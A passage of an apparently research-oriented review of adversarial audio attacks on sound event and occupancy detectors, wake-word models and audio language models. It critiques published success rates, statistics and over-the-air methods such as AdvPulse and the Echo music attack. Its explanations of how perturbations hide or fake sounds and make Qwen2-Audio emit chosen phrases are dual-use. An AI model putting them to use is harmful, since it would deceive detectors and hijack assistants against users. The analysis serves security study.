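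In the worked example, a perturbation lowers each logit less when it has to lower several at once. Suppose someone talks while typing, the detector gives speech and keyboard a probability of 0.90 each, and the two classes have unrelated weights, all with an absolute value of 0.2. For about half the samples, the same change lowers both logits. For the other half, a change that lowers one raises the other, and the attacker can do no better than split these samples evenly between the two classes. Each logit then falls by 1.6 instead of 3.2, which leaves both probabilities at about 0.65, and the detector still reports a human sound. If all thirteen classes were active, each logit would fall by only about 0.7.

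Real classes can be related. Typing and mouse clicks, for example, are both short, sharp sounds, so one perturbation may lower the scores for both. Goodfellow and colleagues claim only that a single perturbation usually cannot align with the weights of every class.

A false presence may also be easier to create because networks assign a far wider range of inputs to a class than people do. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the images that a standard classifier assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. These images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, whereas natural photographs of a class varied in about 20. Many looked like noise to a person. The researchers argue that any image must therefore lie very close to every class. They measured only image models, but if sound classifiers behave the same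 way, a small change to the hum of an empty kitchen would make a classifier label it "cough", and the altered hum need not sound like a cough to a person.

The number of classes matters, but so does how close a sound starts to the threshold. In the worked example, a page turn with a probability of 0.55 needs a logit shift of only 0.2 to fall below 0.5, while an empty second at 0.01 needs a shift of 4.6 to rise above it. For quiet sounds like the page turn, a false absence could therefore be easier to cause in any one second than a false presence.

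### Hiding sounds for half an hour

A device does not usually declare a room empty after one quiet second. Suppose it waits for 30 minutes without a human sound. Chae and Son note that someone working quietly may make a sound only every few minutes, so assume ten sounds in that time. If an attack hides each sound with a probability of 0.9, and the outcomes are independent, it hides all ten with a probability of

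*0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35*

An attack would have to hide each sound with a probability of about 0.99 to conceal a person nine times out of ten. Faking a person's presence may require only one convincing sound every half hour.

The outcomes are unlikely to be fully independent, because the person, the room and the model stay the same. If a perturbation hides either all ten sounds or none, the probability of success is 0.9, rather than the 0.35 expected if the outcomes were independent.

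A timer also requires a detector with very few false alarms. Chae and Son's encoder had a 22% false-alarm rate when its two error rates were equal. At that rate, a 30-minute timer would practically never run out, even in an empty room. The rate would have to be below about 0.04% per second to give an even chance of 30 minutes without a false alarm, again assuming independence. The same encoder would need a much stricter threshold to reach that rate. It would then miss many quiet sounds even without an attack, so the attacker would have fewer to hide, but a fake sound would have to score higher to register.

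A learned model with a memory has no fixed timer, so this arithmetic does not apply directly. Because sounds in Chae and Son's home data clustered around arrivals and departures, a single cough might not make such a model report an empty home as occupied. The attacker might have to imitate the burst of noise that occurs when somebody comes home.

### Raising the noise floor

Steady noise might make a detector miss a person who is present, even if the noise was not optimized against the model. Chae and Son's device subtracts the 10th-percentile level of each ten-second block, so noise that fills a whole block raises that level and makes quiet sounds stand out less. This is an inference from their formula, since they did not treat that case separately.

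Let *S* be the energy of a page turn in one band, *B* the room's background and *N* the added noise. If the background and noise are steady, the page turn's height above the floor after subtraction is

*log((S + B + N) / (B + N))*

If the page turn has nine times the energy of the background, it rises 10 dB above the floor in a quiet room. Adding noise with the same energy as the page turn reduces that rise to 2.8 dB. A cough that rose 30 dB above the floor would still rise 20 dB, so mainly the quiet sounds would disappear. The noise would have to be nearly continuous, because if it paused for more than about a second in each block, the quietest tenth of the frames would still reflect the normal room.

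Noise makes the page turn stand out less in any log-mel spectrogram, with or without the subtraction. The subtraction removes the evidence that the room has become louder, so the network's input resembles a recording of a quiet room with a very faint sound in it. A device that also measured the level before subtraction could detect the change and give less weight to silence as evidence that the room is empty.

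One of Chae and Son's tests suggests that moderate noise would not be enough. The human sounds in the contest mixtures ranged from 6 dB below the background to 6 dB above it, and the encoder still reached an AUC of 0.96. The page turn in the noisy example falls within that range, about half a decibel below the combined background and noise. However, noise that lowered every score could push quiet sounds below a fixed threshold without reducing the AUC.

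## Attacks computed on recordings

In most published attacks on sound classifiers, software adds the perturbation to an audio file and feeds the result directly to the model, with no loudspeaker, room or microphone in between. Of these attacks, the one by Su and colleagues comes closest to causing a false presence or a false absence. It inserts or deletes chosen sounds in a detector's output.

### Editing the detector's timeline

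A sound event detector outputs a grid with one row for each class of sound and one column for each short time step. A cell is 1 if the detector reports that class at that time step and 0 otherwise. The attacker picks a target region, for example the "speech" row from the fourth second to the seventh, and the value its cells should take. Every cell outside the region should keep its original value.

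The adversarial loss adds up the detector's loss over the target region, with the attacker's chosen values as the correct answers. If the goal is to delete speech, a cell where the detector is still 90% sure of speech adds 2.30, and a cell where the probability has fallen to 20% adds 0.22. The preservation loss compares all the other cells with the detector's original output. It rises if hiding the speech also wipes out a running tap or makes a dog appear. The attack takes repeated gradient steps to minimise

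*total loss = adversarial loss + α × preservation loss*

where *α* sets how heavily accidental changes count.

The perturbation covers only the target region, to leave the rest of the recording unaltered. But the detector uses the sound before and after as context, so altering three seconds can change its output for the neighbouring ones. Su and colleagues found that without the preservation loss, an attack often made the detector report sounds the attacker had not intended.

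If an occupancy detector responds only to human sounds, an attacker could hide a cough by making the detector mistake it for a printer. This would work as well as making the detector miss the cough entirely.

### What the success rates count

Su and colleagues knew all the parameters of the two detectors they attacked. One, a CRNN, combines convolutional and recurrent layers and won a public contest in 2017. The other, ATST-SED, is a newer transformer model. The researchers drew 1,000 clips at random from two collections: DESED, which has ten-second clips of household sound, and TUT-SED, whose longer street recordings they cut into 25-second clips. Each edit lasted three seconds. They scored the results with three ratios:

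*attack success = target cells changed as intended / all target cells*

*unintended edits = other cells changed / all other cells*

*editing precision = cells that match the attacker's goal / all cells*

The table compares their attack with an older one from speech recognition, which perturbs the whole clip. The rows for no attack are calculated from the published figures.

| Attack | Detector | Attack success | Unintended edits | Editing precision | SNR |
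|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | CRNN | 81.81% | 5.18% | 94.56% | 20.16 dB |
| Su and colleagues | ATST-SED | 91.77% | 0.67% | 99.11% | 13.55 dB |
| Whole-clip attack | CRNN | 91.30% | 12.23% | 87.84% | 12.96 dB |
| Whole-clip attack | ATST-SED | 99.11% | 3.57% | 96.51% | 9.32 dB |
| None | CRNN | 0% | 0% | about 98% | – |
| None | ATST-SED | 0% | 0% | about 97% | – |

Editing precision is a poor measure of the attack here because most of the grid lies outside the target. Judging from the three ratios together, the target made up about 2% of the cells for the CRNN and 3% for ATST-SED, so an unchanged recording would score about 98% and 97%. The attack on the CRNN scored lower than an unchanged recording would, and it changed about three cells by accident for every one it changed on purpose. The attack on ATST-SED changed only about one cell by accident for every four it changed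 on purpose.

The success rate is more informative, but it counts cells rather than clips. When the attack tries to hide three seconds of speech and changes 82% of the cells, about half a second is left on average. Su and colleagues don't report how the failures are spread across clips. If every clip kept half a second of speech, a device that flags any second containing a human sound would still detect the person every time, but if the failures were concentrated in a few clips, it would miss most people. When the attack inserts speech instead, half a second of missing speech would hardly matter.

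They also combine insertions and deletions into one success rate, and give no separate results for speech or any other human sound. The whole-clip attack changed 99% of the target cells on ATST-SED, so most deletions must have worked unless they were very rare among the edits.

An attacker who only wants to turn the lights off has little use for precision and would probably prefer the whole-clip attack, whose main drawback is a louder perturbation. Longer attacks are also louder. When Su and colleagues made three two-second edits in each clip, their attack's success rate rose slightly, to 83% and 97%, but the SNR fell to 16.77 and 9.84 dB.

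### How audible the changes are

An SNR in decibels converts to an amplitude ratio as follows:

*perturbation amplitude / sound amplitude = 10^(−SNR/20)*

At an SNR of 20.16 dB, the perturbation has about 10% of the amplitude of the original sound, and at 13.55 dB it has about 21%. But Su and colleagues average the SNR over the whole clip, although the perturbation lasts only three seconds. If the clip is equally loud throughout, the perturbation's amplitude during those three seconds is about 28% of the original sound's for the CRNN and 38% for ATST-SED, or only 11 and 8 dB below it.

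Su and colleagues allowed each sample to change by up to 0.02 on the CRNN and 0.05 on ATST-SED, which is 20 and 50 times the "virtually inaudible" limit from the worked example. Ordinary hiss at those levels would be easy to hear. A perturbation might be less noticeable if its energy fell into the same frequency bands as the sound it is added to, but the study included no listening test.

SNR is also a weak predictor of what people notice. In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) asked 200 volunteers to compare music clips with altered versions. SNR correlated with their judgements at 0.18 when they rated similarity and 0.26 when they chose the closer of two versions. The correlation may be stronger for perturbations like Su and colleagues', because some of the alterations in this study were changes of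 pitch or speed, which greatly lower the SNR without adding any noise.

Listening tests in studies of attacked speech show that a recording can be easy to understand and still sound wrong. In *SirenAttack* (2019), listeners recognised 92% of attacked spoken commands and 93.5% of clean ones, but 38.5% of the participants found the attacked commands a little noisy and another 10.5% found them noisy. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) used a model of human hearing to hide its perturbations, but they also had to survive distortion, which made them easier to hear. Listeners reported noise in 83% of the recordings with these perturbations and in 6% of the clean ones.

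Audibility is mainly a problem for an attacker who targets people without their knowledge, for example through an app that switches off the lights while they are still in the room. A burglar in an otherwise empty house has nobody to hide the noise from, and neither does a resident who wants to avoid detection by their own device.

### Gunshots are easier to fake than to hide

Ntalampiras reported the two kinds of error separately for the classifier that distinguishes gunshots and car crashes from street background. Without an attack, the classifier was 99.1% accurate on about four hours of professional sound effects. Ntalampiras describes an attacker who knows nothing about the model, but all four attack methods use gradients, so the test was in effect white-box.

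The best method turned nearly 100% of the background clips into alarms. The best result for turning alarms into background was about 15%, even with a larger perturbation. Ntalampiras suggests that abrupt sounds such as gunshots are hard to smooth away. The attacked spectrograms support this explanation, since the perturbations tended to add energy in new places rather than distort existing sounds.

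The 15% result came from a method that takes a single gradient step. That method did better than its many-step version, which should do at least as well if the search is properly tuned, so a better search might hide far more gunshots. The false-alarm result may not carry over to real sound, because Ntalampiras altered the spectrogram directly, and an arbitrary spectrogram need not correspond to any sound an attacker could play.

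In a home, the contrast probably holds better for loud, distinctive sounds such as a slamming door than for quiet ones such as a page turn.

Even a successful attack on a human sound may leave the person detectable, because the new label may be another human sound. In 2019, Subramanian and colleagues used many-step methods to fool 41-class sound classifiers almost every time, but the new labels followed no acoustic pattern. One method produced the label "tearing" more often than any other. When the researchers chose the new label, changing one musical instrument to a similar one took no less perturbation than changing it to a very different one. An attacker who only pushes a cough away from the label "cough" therefore can't predict the new label.

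### One perturbation for every word

All these attacks compute a new perturbation for each recording. In *AudiDoS*, Gong, Ramos and colleagues (2019) wanted a single perturbation that would disrupt any spoken command at any moment, so that an attacker could play it in a loop. They call this a denial-of-service attack because the aim is to make a voice assistant useless rather than to control it.

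Their method is designed to cause any error rather than a particular wrong answer. A neural network recognises a word by the pattern of units that respond to it, so they searched for a short sound that masks this pattern by making as many units as possible respond at once. During the search, they shifted the sound in time at random so that it would work without being aligned with the speech.

The main target was a network that recognises 35 spoken words, and the attackers knew its parameters. Without an attack it misrecognised 3.4% of the words. At the stronger of two perturbation levels, about 27 dB below the speech, the results on files were:

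| Sound added to the recording | Words misrecognised |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 31% |
| Perturbation aligned with the word | 87% |
| Perturbation shifted in time | 78% |

The random noise in this experiment was limited to the same size as the perturbation, so most of the perturbation's effect came from how it was computed. The study's headline error rate of 78% comes from a separate test with loudspeakers, in which plain noise alone caused an error rate of 48%.

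Random noise accounted for much more of the increase in errors when Gong and colleagues attacked DeepSpeech2, a model that transcribes whole sentences. On audiobook recordings, 8% of characters were wrong without an attack, 58% with random noise and 76% with the perturbation shifted in time.

These results don't transfer easily to detecting people. A model that mistakes "right" for "left" has still detected speech. To cause a false absence, the perturbation would have to push all speech out of the human classes, and this experiment doesn't test that. Making many units respond at once might even raise the score of some human class and cause a false presence. Two findings do carry over to person detection: one sound can disrupt many recordings it was not computed for, and poor timing only partly reduces its effect.

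### Attacks through an audio codec

A many-step attack needs seconds of computing for each recording, which is too slow for live sound. Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026), in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, moved most of this computing to a training phase. They used a neural audio codec, a pair of networks that compresses sound into a much shorter list of numbers, called latents, and turns the latents back into sound. They inserted a third network between the two, which takes the latents and a desired wrong label and outputs a small change. They trained this network with gradients from the model under attack, so this is also a white-box attack. After training, the network needs only one pass for each new recording.

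They tested it on four tasks, each with its own model. The slower method in the table is the Carlini–Wagner attack, which runs a new search for each recording.

| Task | Accuracy before the attack | Chosen label reached, codec attack | Chosen label reached, slower method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten urban sounds | 86% | 97.17% | 92.21%, in 6 seconds |
| Ten types of city scene | 77% | 94.07% | 96.65%, in 39 seconds |
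| 35 spoken words | 98% | 77.65% | 66.22%, in 13 seconds |
| Verifying a speaker's identity | 99.7% | 99.80% | 82.64%, in 66 seconds |

The codec attack took less than 7 milliseconds in every case. It succeeded less often on spoken words, possibly because a one-second word depends on brief details, which are harder to change through the latents than the overall sound of a street. In a home, a steady background might likewise be easier to disguise from a detector than a single cough, but nobody has tested this.

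The researchers say their method avoids audible artefacts, but they report neither a signal-to-noise ratio nor a listening test. They also don't say how often the codec alone changes a label. Compressing and restoring a sound loses some detail, and a control without the added change would show how much of the effect comes from that loss.

The network's speed is of limited use to an attacker, because the network must receive a sound before it can alter it, and its output replaces the whole recording. Software between the microphone and the classifier could make that replacement, but a loudspeaker across the room couldn't, because the microphone would still pick up the original sound.

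### Fooling a model the attacker has never seen

Transfer experiments are more relevant to a burglar or a malicious app without access to the model's parameters. Su and colleagues did none, and Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani left them to future work. Alexandropoulos (2025), in *Adversarial attacks and robustness in deep neural networks for sound event detection*, instead attacked sound event detectors with two search methods that need no access to the parameters.

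Early attacks transferred poorly between classifiers. In the 2019 study, at most 10% of the perturbations computed for one classifier worked on the other four. In a follow-up, *A Study on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, Subramanian, Pankajakshan and colleagues computed new perturbations on one of these networks and tested them on the other four. Two of the four used exactly the same log-mel input as the source network, and the attack changed 41% and 44% of their correct labels. It changed only 9% on a network with different spectrogram settings and 4.5% on one that takes the raw waveform as input.

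The new perturbations were also much louder, with an average SNR of about 29 dB instead of 50, which probably explains part of the improvement. Noise alone does not explain the higher figures, since white noise at an SNR of 20 dB, which is louder still, changed only 21% of the labels in the 2019 study, but the lower figures could be little more than the effect of noise.

Transfer also depended on the sound. On one of the networks with the same input, the attack worked on 85% of the recordings of a drawer opening or closing, about twice the average. This is the kind of sound that reveals that someone is home. But all these networks were trained on the same public dataset, an advantage that an attacker would not have against a product.

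The form of the input also matters. In *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (2022), attacks transferred less between classifiers trained on MFCCs, a more compact summary of the spectrum, than between those trained on ordinary spectrograms. *SoundBreak* (2026) tested attacks on large models that process sound, video and text together. Altering only the sound succeeded up to 96% of the time on the model under attack, but the attacks transferred poorly to models with a different design.

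Results differ when developers build on the same public components. *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer, 2026) studied CLAP, a family of networks trained to match sounds with written descriptions. Many developers use a public CLAP encoder as the first stage of their own system. The researchers computed attacks on four public versions and tried them on other systems without first querying those systems.

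The first attack adds a small perturbation to an existing recording. The second generates a new recording, for example of a different dog, that should still sound like a dog but that CLAP labels as something else. The table gives the share of correct labels that each attack changed on ESC-50, a collection of everyday sounds.

| System | Its encoder | Perturbed recording | Generated recording |
|---|---|---|---|
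| Audio Flamingo 1 | A public CLAP encoder, unchanged | 71% | 88% |
| Pengi | A public CLAP encoder, trained further | 50% | 86% |
| Audio Flamingo 2 | Trained independently | 18% | 69% |

Forcing one particular wrong label was much harder. On Audio Flamingo 2, it worked for 3% of the perturbed recordings and 8% of the generated ones. Audio Flamingo 2 was also an easy target, because it labels fewer than half of the clean recordings correctly. Two other audio models, rather than people, judged whether a generated dog recording still sounded like a dog.

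Some published attacks on systems that describe recordings in words involve human sounds. A perturbation made one system describe a snoring man as several gunshots. A generated recording of fireworks led Audio Flamingo 2 to report a person walking on a wooden floor in shoes. The researchers selected these examples, so they show that such errors are possible but not how common they are.

In a home, an attacker could use the generated recordings to fake a person's presence. An app or a video could play an ordinary-sounding clip that the detector mistakes for footsteps. The recordings can't hide a real person, because the attacker doesn't control the sounds that person makes. The attack also depends on the product's encoder. Chae and Son trained their own small encoder, so the attack wouldn't apply to their system.

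### What happens between the file and the device

An attacker who works on files has the whole recording, can deliver the altered audio to the model without distortion and, in most of these studies, has access to the model itself. The success rates are therefore a rough upper limit on how often the same perturbations would succeed in a home, though a louder or better-designed attack could exceed them.

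Distorting an adversarial recording can stop most attacks from working. In *Robustness of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, Subramanian, Benetos and Sandler (2019) took the successful files from the earlier 2019 study and distorted them in ways that a loudspeaker, room or phone might. Only 4% of the files still produced the attacker's label after the simulated echo of a large hall, and only 3% did after white noise at 20 dB. Low-quality MP3 compression left 45% working.

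A living room echoes far less than a hall, and these perturbations were extremely faint, with SNRs of 50 dB or more. Louder perturbations can be more robust. When Su and colleagues reduced the sampling rate of their attacked files and then restored it, the success rate fell from 92% to 51% on ATST-SED, but only from 82% to 72% on the CRNN. An attacker can also include echoes and noise when computing the perturbation.

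Timing is harder to fix. Even an attacker who knew in advance exactly how a cough would sound would not have enough information to compute the correct perturbation, because it also depends on later sounds. Su and colleagues' detectors classify each moment partly by its context, and Chae and Son's noise floor depends on a whole ten-second block.

Tests on recordings also measure only the classifier's output, but a home device then applies a timer or a memory to that output. With Amazon's seven-minute timer, an attacker would need 140 three-second edits in a row to hide a person who keeps making sounds, and Su and colleagues tried at most ten such edits in one clip.

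## Attacks played aloud to microphones and commercial devices

When a perturbation computed on a recording is played aloud, the loudspeaker, room and microphone all distort it before the detector processes it, which stops many perturbations from working. Attackers can compensate by computing sounds that work under many conditions, and researchers have used such sounds to mislead a real smart speaker and several recent audio models. None of these experiments tested a system that detects whether a person is present.

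### What the air does to a perturbation

Suppose someone coughs while a loudspeaker across the room plays a perturbation. The microphone picks up

*y = h₁ ∗ x + h₂ ∗ shift(δ, τ) + w*

Here *x* is the cough, *δ* the perturbation, *τ* the delay between them and *w* the background noise, while *h₁* and *h₂* are the room impulse responses from the person and from the loudspeaker to the microphone. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which replaces each sample of a sound with the series of echoes it produces. An attacker who alters a file adds *δ* directly to *x*, whereas one in the room chooses only *δ* and, very roughly, *τ*.

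Small changes in the loudspeaker's position matter because sound travels only about 2 centimetres between one sample and the next at 16,000 samples per second. Moving the loudspeaker back by that distance delays the perturbation by one sample. This delay is half a cycle at 8,000 Hz, which turns every peak into a trough, but only about 1% of a cycle at 200 Hz, which hardly matters. The high-frequency detail of a perturbation is therefore the hardest part to deliver to the microphone.

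Many detectors use only the energy in each frequency band, which does not depend on the exact position of the peaks. But when a cough and a perturbation overlap in the same band, their combined energy does depend on how their peaks line up:

*energy = A² + D² + 2AD cos φ*

*A* is the amplitude of the cough, *D* is the amplitude of the perturbation, and *φ* is the phase difference between them. Suppose *D* is 30% of *A*. An attacker who controls the phase, as when altering an audio file directly, can lower the energy in the band by 3.1 dB or raise it by 2.3 dB. If the phase is random, the last term averages to zero, and the energy rises by 0.4 dB on average.

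An attacker in the room can't reliably remove energy from a cough. They can only add sound to cover the cough or make its pattern look like something else. This probably makes a false absence harder to cause over the air than on a file. A false presence is less affected because it only requires adding sound to a quiet room.

The attacker also loses control of the signal-to-noise ratio. In open space, sound from a small loudspeaker is 9.5 dB weaker at three metres than at one metre. Echoes make the difference smaller indoors, but the ratio still depends on where the loudspeaker and the residents are, and a resident who walks towards the device becomes harder to hide.

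### One sound for many rooms

The usual remedy is to simulate many conditions and look for a perturbation that works in most of them. Li, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *AdvPulse*, searched for the *δ* that

*minimises the average of L(f(x + h ∗ shift(δ, τ) + w), t) + α‖δ‖*

The target *t* is the output the attacker wants, ‖*δ*‖ is the overall size of the perturbation, and *α* sets the weight given to that size. The average covers many recordings *x*, delays *τ*, room responses *h* and background noises *w*. At each step, the software draws a random combination of these, computes the gradient and adjusts *δ* slightly. Li and colleagues used 218 responses measured in real rooms. They also filtered out frequencies that ordinary loudspeakers reproduce poorly, and added a term that favors perturbations resembling an everyday sound such as birdsong.

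Averaging over delays rules out some perturbations. The linear detector in the worked example multiplies each sample by a fixed weight. If the attacker can't control the timing, any of the weights may multiply a given sample of the perturbation, and over all possible delays the increases and decreases in the detector's output cancel. Real detectors are easier to attack in this respect because they respond to patterns of energy over time and frequency, which change little when a sound starts slightly later.

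Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, measured the effect of the simulation. They attacked Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound as input, with full knowledge of its parameters. They computed short noises meant to make the model output a chosen phrase, played them on a laptop, recorded them with a phone and gave it the recordings.

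| Distortions simulated during the search | Chosen phrase produced |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Time shifts | 0% |
| Time shifts and added noise | 0% |
| Time shifts and missing frequency bands | 70% |
| All three | 100% |

Removing random frequency bands during the search forces the attack to spread its effect over many frequencies, so it still works if the loudspeaker or the phone loses some of them. The percentages are based on ten answers the model generated with different random seeds, and are weak evidence of how often the attack would succeed in another room or with other equipment.

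In *Adversarial Music*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2019) also found that their attack on a real Amazon Echo stopped working when they left out the simulated rooms.

### Breaking glass near Google Nest devices

Masking noise requires none of this computation. In *Audio Attacks and Defenses against AED Systems*, dos Santos and Nilizadeh tested it on Google's Nest Mini and Nest Hub, which at the time could detect breaking glass. They broke bottles, cups and plates one or two metres from the devices. In some trials, they played white noise or background noise, which in the study includes traffic, music and people talking, through portable loudspeakers. They also played recordings of breaking glass with no added noise.

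| Sound near the devices | Detected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded glass breaks from a loudspeaker | 0 of 15 | 0% |
| Real breakages, no added noise | 6 of 18 | 33% |
| Real breakages, background noise | 2 of 18 | 11% |
| Real breakages, white noise | 1 of 12 | 8% |

The counts are too small to establish the study's conclusion that the devices are vulnerable to noise. Across the trials with and without background noise, the devices detected a total of 8 of 36 breakages. If the noise had no effect, a split of those eight detections at least as uneven as six and two would occur by chance 23% of the time (Fisher's exact test, *p* = 0.23). For white noise, *p* is 0.19.

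Pooling the two kinds of noise gives 3 detections in 30 breakages, against 6 in 18 without noise. The *p* of 0.06 is still above the usual threshold of 0.05, and pooling is questionable because the white noise was 5 dB louder than the background noise. Noise may well have reduced detection by two thirds, but the data are also compatible with no effect. The researchers would have needed to break about 60 items in each condition to have an 80% chance of confirming a real drop from 33% to 11%.

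A bigger problem is that the devices missed 12 of 18 breakages with no attacker present. With so few trials, their true detection rate could be from 13% to 59%. One possible reason for the misses is that the room was never quiet. Dos Santos and Nilizadeh measured 60 dB before they played any noise, whereas *AdvPulse* reports about 40 dB in an office and an apartment, and about 60 dB for speech. Another possible reason is that Google designed the feature for windows rather than cups.

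The sound was clear enough for another model to recognise. Phones next to the Nest devices recorded the breakages, and the researchers' own classifier identified the recordings with 100% accuracy. But this classifier only had to tell breaking glass from sounds such as fans, pumps and music. A commercial alarm needs a much stricter threshold because it has to run for months without a false alarm, so the comparison does not show that Google's model was worse.

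The difference between real and recorded glass is the strongest statistical result in the experiment. The devices responded to real breaking glass in 6 of 18 trials and to recordings in 0 of 15 (Fisher's test, *p* = 0.02). The study suggests that the devices respond only to real sounds. Alternatively, a portable loudspeaker may be unable to reproduce the loud, sharp onset of breaking glass. If so, a home device would have little protection against recorded speech or coughing, which loudspeakers reproduce well.

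The background noise could have the opposite effect on person detection. Recorded conversation would help mask breaking glass, but a human-sound detector would correctly classify the conversation as speech and report a person. White noise is a more plausible way to cause a false absence, and it would mask a page turn far more easily than a breaking plate. But anyone at home would notice it at the 75 dB used in this experiment.

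### Training and denoising against noise

Dos Santos and Nilizadeh also tested noise on their own classifiers, one for breaking glass and one for gunshots. Each was 99% accurate on a clean test set of 150 target sounds and 150 other sounds. When they added traffic and talking 10 dB quieter than the target sounds, accuracy fell to 71% for glass and 92% for gunshots.

These figures understate the effect because half of each test set was unaltered. If the classifiers still recognised nearly all the unaltered sounds, they missed about 58% of the glass breaks and 16% of the gunshots.

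White noise had a much greater effect on gunshots. The study reports a success rate of nearly 100% at a noise level of 0.05, or 5% of the recording's highest peak. However, accuracy at that level was 59%, which corresponds to about 82% of gunshots missed if the noise was again added only to the targets. The level is also higher than it sounds, because a gunshot reaches its peak for only an instant, while the noise continues through the whole recording and can drown out everything after the bang. The glass classifier was still 93% accurate at the same level.

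The researchers then added noisy sounds to the training data to make the classifiers more robust. They call this adversarial training, although the noise was not computed to fool any model. Accuracy rose to between 98% and 100% at every noise level.

The results with background noise probably overstate the classifier's accuracy. The researchers added the noise only to the target sounds, both in training and in the test, so a classifier could get a perfect score by learning to label traffic noise as a gunshot. A human-sound detector with the same flaw would report a person whenever a lorry drove past. A fair test would add the noise to the other sounds as well. The study is inconsistent about whether the researchers did this when training with white noise.

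Their other defence was spectral gating, which turns down any frequency band that is quieter than the estimated noise. It helped only slightly against background noise, raising accuracy from 71% to 74% for glass and from 92% to 94% for gunshots. For gunshots in the strongest white noise, accuracy rose from 50% to 57%.

For glass in white noise, accuracy rose from 61% to 98% at the strongest noise level but fell from 93% to 57% at a weaker one. The study's text mentions an improvement of only about 1%. Without an explanation for these discrepancies, the experiment provides little support for using spectral gating in a home device.

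### Music that blocked Alexa's wake word

The 2019 attack on the Echo is much better evidence of a computed attack working on a real product, because it included the control that the Nest experiment lacked. Li and colleagues wanted to stop an Echo from responding to the word "Alexa". They did not have Amazon's wake-word model, so they built an imitation from the design Amazon's researchers had published and trained it on their own data. They then used the imitation to compute a piece of guitar-like music, adjusting the pitch and volume of each note, and played it to the real device.

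Two people said "Alexa" at about 70 dB from various positions. Adding up the published trials gives these totals:

| Loudness of the attack music | Times the Echo responded |
|---|---|
| 70 dB | 20 of 270 (7%) |
| 60 dB | 27 of 270 (10%) |
| 50 dB | 62 of 270 (23%) |
| 40 dB | 107 of 270 (40%) |

With the loudspeaker 2.3 metres from the Echo and the music at 70 dB, the device responded 14 times out of 90 during the attack music. It responded 89 times out of 90 during real guitar music and 89 times during random music from the same synthesiser, so nearly the whole effect came from how the attack music was computed.

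The headline figure is less reliable. Li and colleagues report that the Echo's F1 score fell from 92.5% to 11.0%, based on a recall of 10% and a precision of 11%. That precision would mean about eight false activations for every correct one, yet the study describes false activations as uncommon. The room was also unusually quiet, with a reported background level of 20 dB, so the faintest music might have had less effect in an ordinary home.

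The music had to be playing when the person spoke. The Echo never responded when the music started one second before the word, but responded every time when it started one second after. An attacker can avoid having to time the music by playing it in a loop, which blocked all but 4 of 90 attempts.

Looped music would also suit an attacker who wants to hide a person, but music that blocks one fixed word may not suppress all the sounds people make. An occupancy model might also learn to treat music as a sign that somebody is home, which would undermine the attack.

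The experiment still matters because it showed that an attack computed on an imitation of a product's model can work on the product itself. But it tested a wake-word model from 2019, not the one in current Echo devices.

### Half a second of birdsong

*AdvPulse*, from the following year, dealt with an attacker who doesn't know when someone will speak or exactly how they will sound. Li and colleagues computed half-second sounds resembling birdsong, which many people would take for a phone notification. They attacked two models whose parameters they knew, one that identified which of ten people was speaking and one that recognised ten spoken commands.

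An attack counted as successful only if the model gave the wrong answer that the attacker had chosen. An ordinary chirp would rarely cause that error repeatedly, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In an office and an apartment, about 89% of attempts succeeded on the speaker model and 90% on the command model. In a moving car, where road noise was louder than the attack, the rates fell to 74% and 78%.

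Four volunteers then spoke commands into a phone running the command model while a laptop or loudspeaker played the attack. The attack succeeded in 237 of 240 attempts. In a separate test with one person, whose voice measured about 60 dB, it succeeded 94% of the time at 50 dB and 64% of the time at 45 dB, which was close to the background noise level.

Li and colleagues computed a separate sound for each pair of correct and incorrect answers, 90 for each model, so these sounds are not fully universal. The sound that changes "yes" to "stop" works on many recordings of "yes", but the attacker has to know that the victim will say "yes". An attacker hiding a person's presence would also need to know whether the next sound will be a cough or a drawer, or find one adversarial sound that works on both.

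The short chirp is also less useful against a sound event detector. The command model gives one answer for a whole second of audio, so disrupting part of that second can be enough. A detector that decides moment by moment could still pick up the rest of a conversation. To hide the person, the attacker would have to repeat the chirp constantly, and it would no longer pass for a notification.

Making a detector register a person who isn't there takes only one short sound, so this method suits that attack better. *AdvPulse* did not test it, however. Both models were limited to ten outputs that all involved a person speaking, so neither had an output for nobody being there.

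### Noise that audio language models interpret as speech

In 2025, Sadasivan and colleagues came closer to faking a person's presence. The laptop played only noises without speech, but Qwen2-Audio output phrases such as "Hey Qwen", as if someone had spoken. A home device with a similar weakness might report a person in response to a burst of noise in an empty room.

The result depends on full access to the model, which Sadasivan and colleagues had but an attacker rarely would. Their model is also far larger than the classifiers in home devices. When they changed the sampling rate of the recorded attack by 20%, its success rate dropped from 100% to zero.

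In another experiment, a computed noise played alongside speech recordings to make the model transcribe the speech wrongly. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the words it outputs, with 1 meaning complete certainty. Across 25 recordings, average perplexity was about 1 with no added noise, 3 with random noise of similar strength and 14 with the computed noise. The attack affected some recordings much more than others.

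In a larger test on files, random noise also caused part of the damage but not most of it. Sadasivan and colleagues set a threshold that only 1% of clean recordings exceeded. At the louder of two noise levels, 17% of recordings with random noise exceeded it, compared with 63% of those with computed noise.

More recent work on speech recognition finds equally large effects. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) played 100 spoken sentences through a loudspeaker and recorded them with phones. The word error rate was 7% for normal recordings and 78% for attacked ones, so playback alone did little harm. The paper tested only one indoor setting and did not compare the attack with ordinary noise.

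Like the file-based attacks on spoken words, these transcription attacks would not necessarily hide the person speaking. They may also alert the victim, since *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) notes that people can typically hear such attacks.

Much of the field concentrates on speech, with much less attention to coughs, footsteps and closing doors. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, covers attacks on speech recognition and on systems that verify a speaker's identity in its part on hearing.

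### Everyday sounds outdoors and in a car

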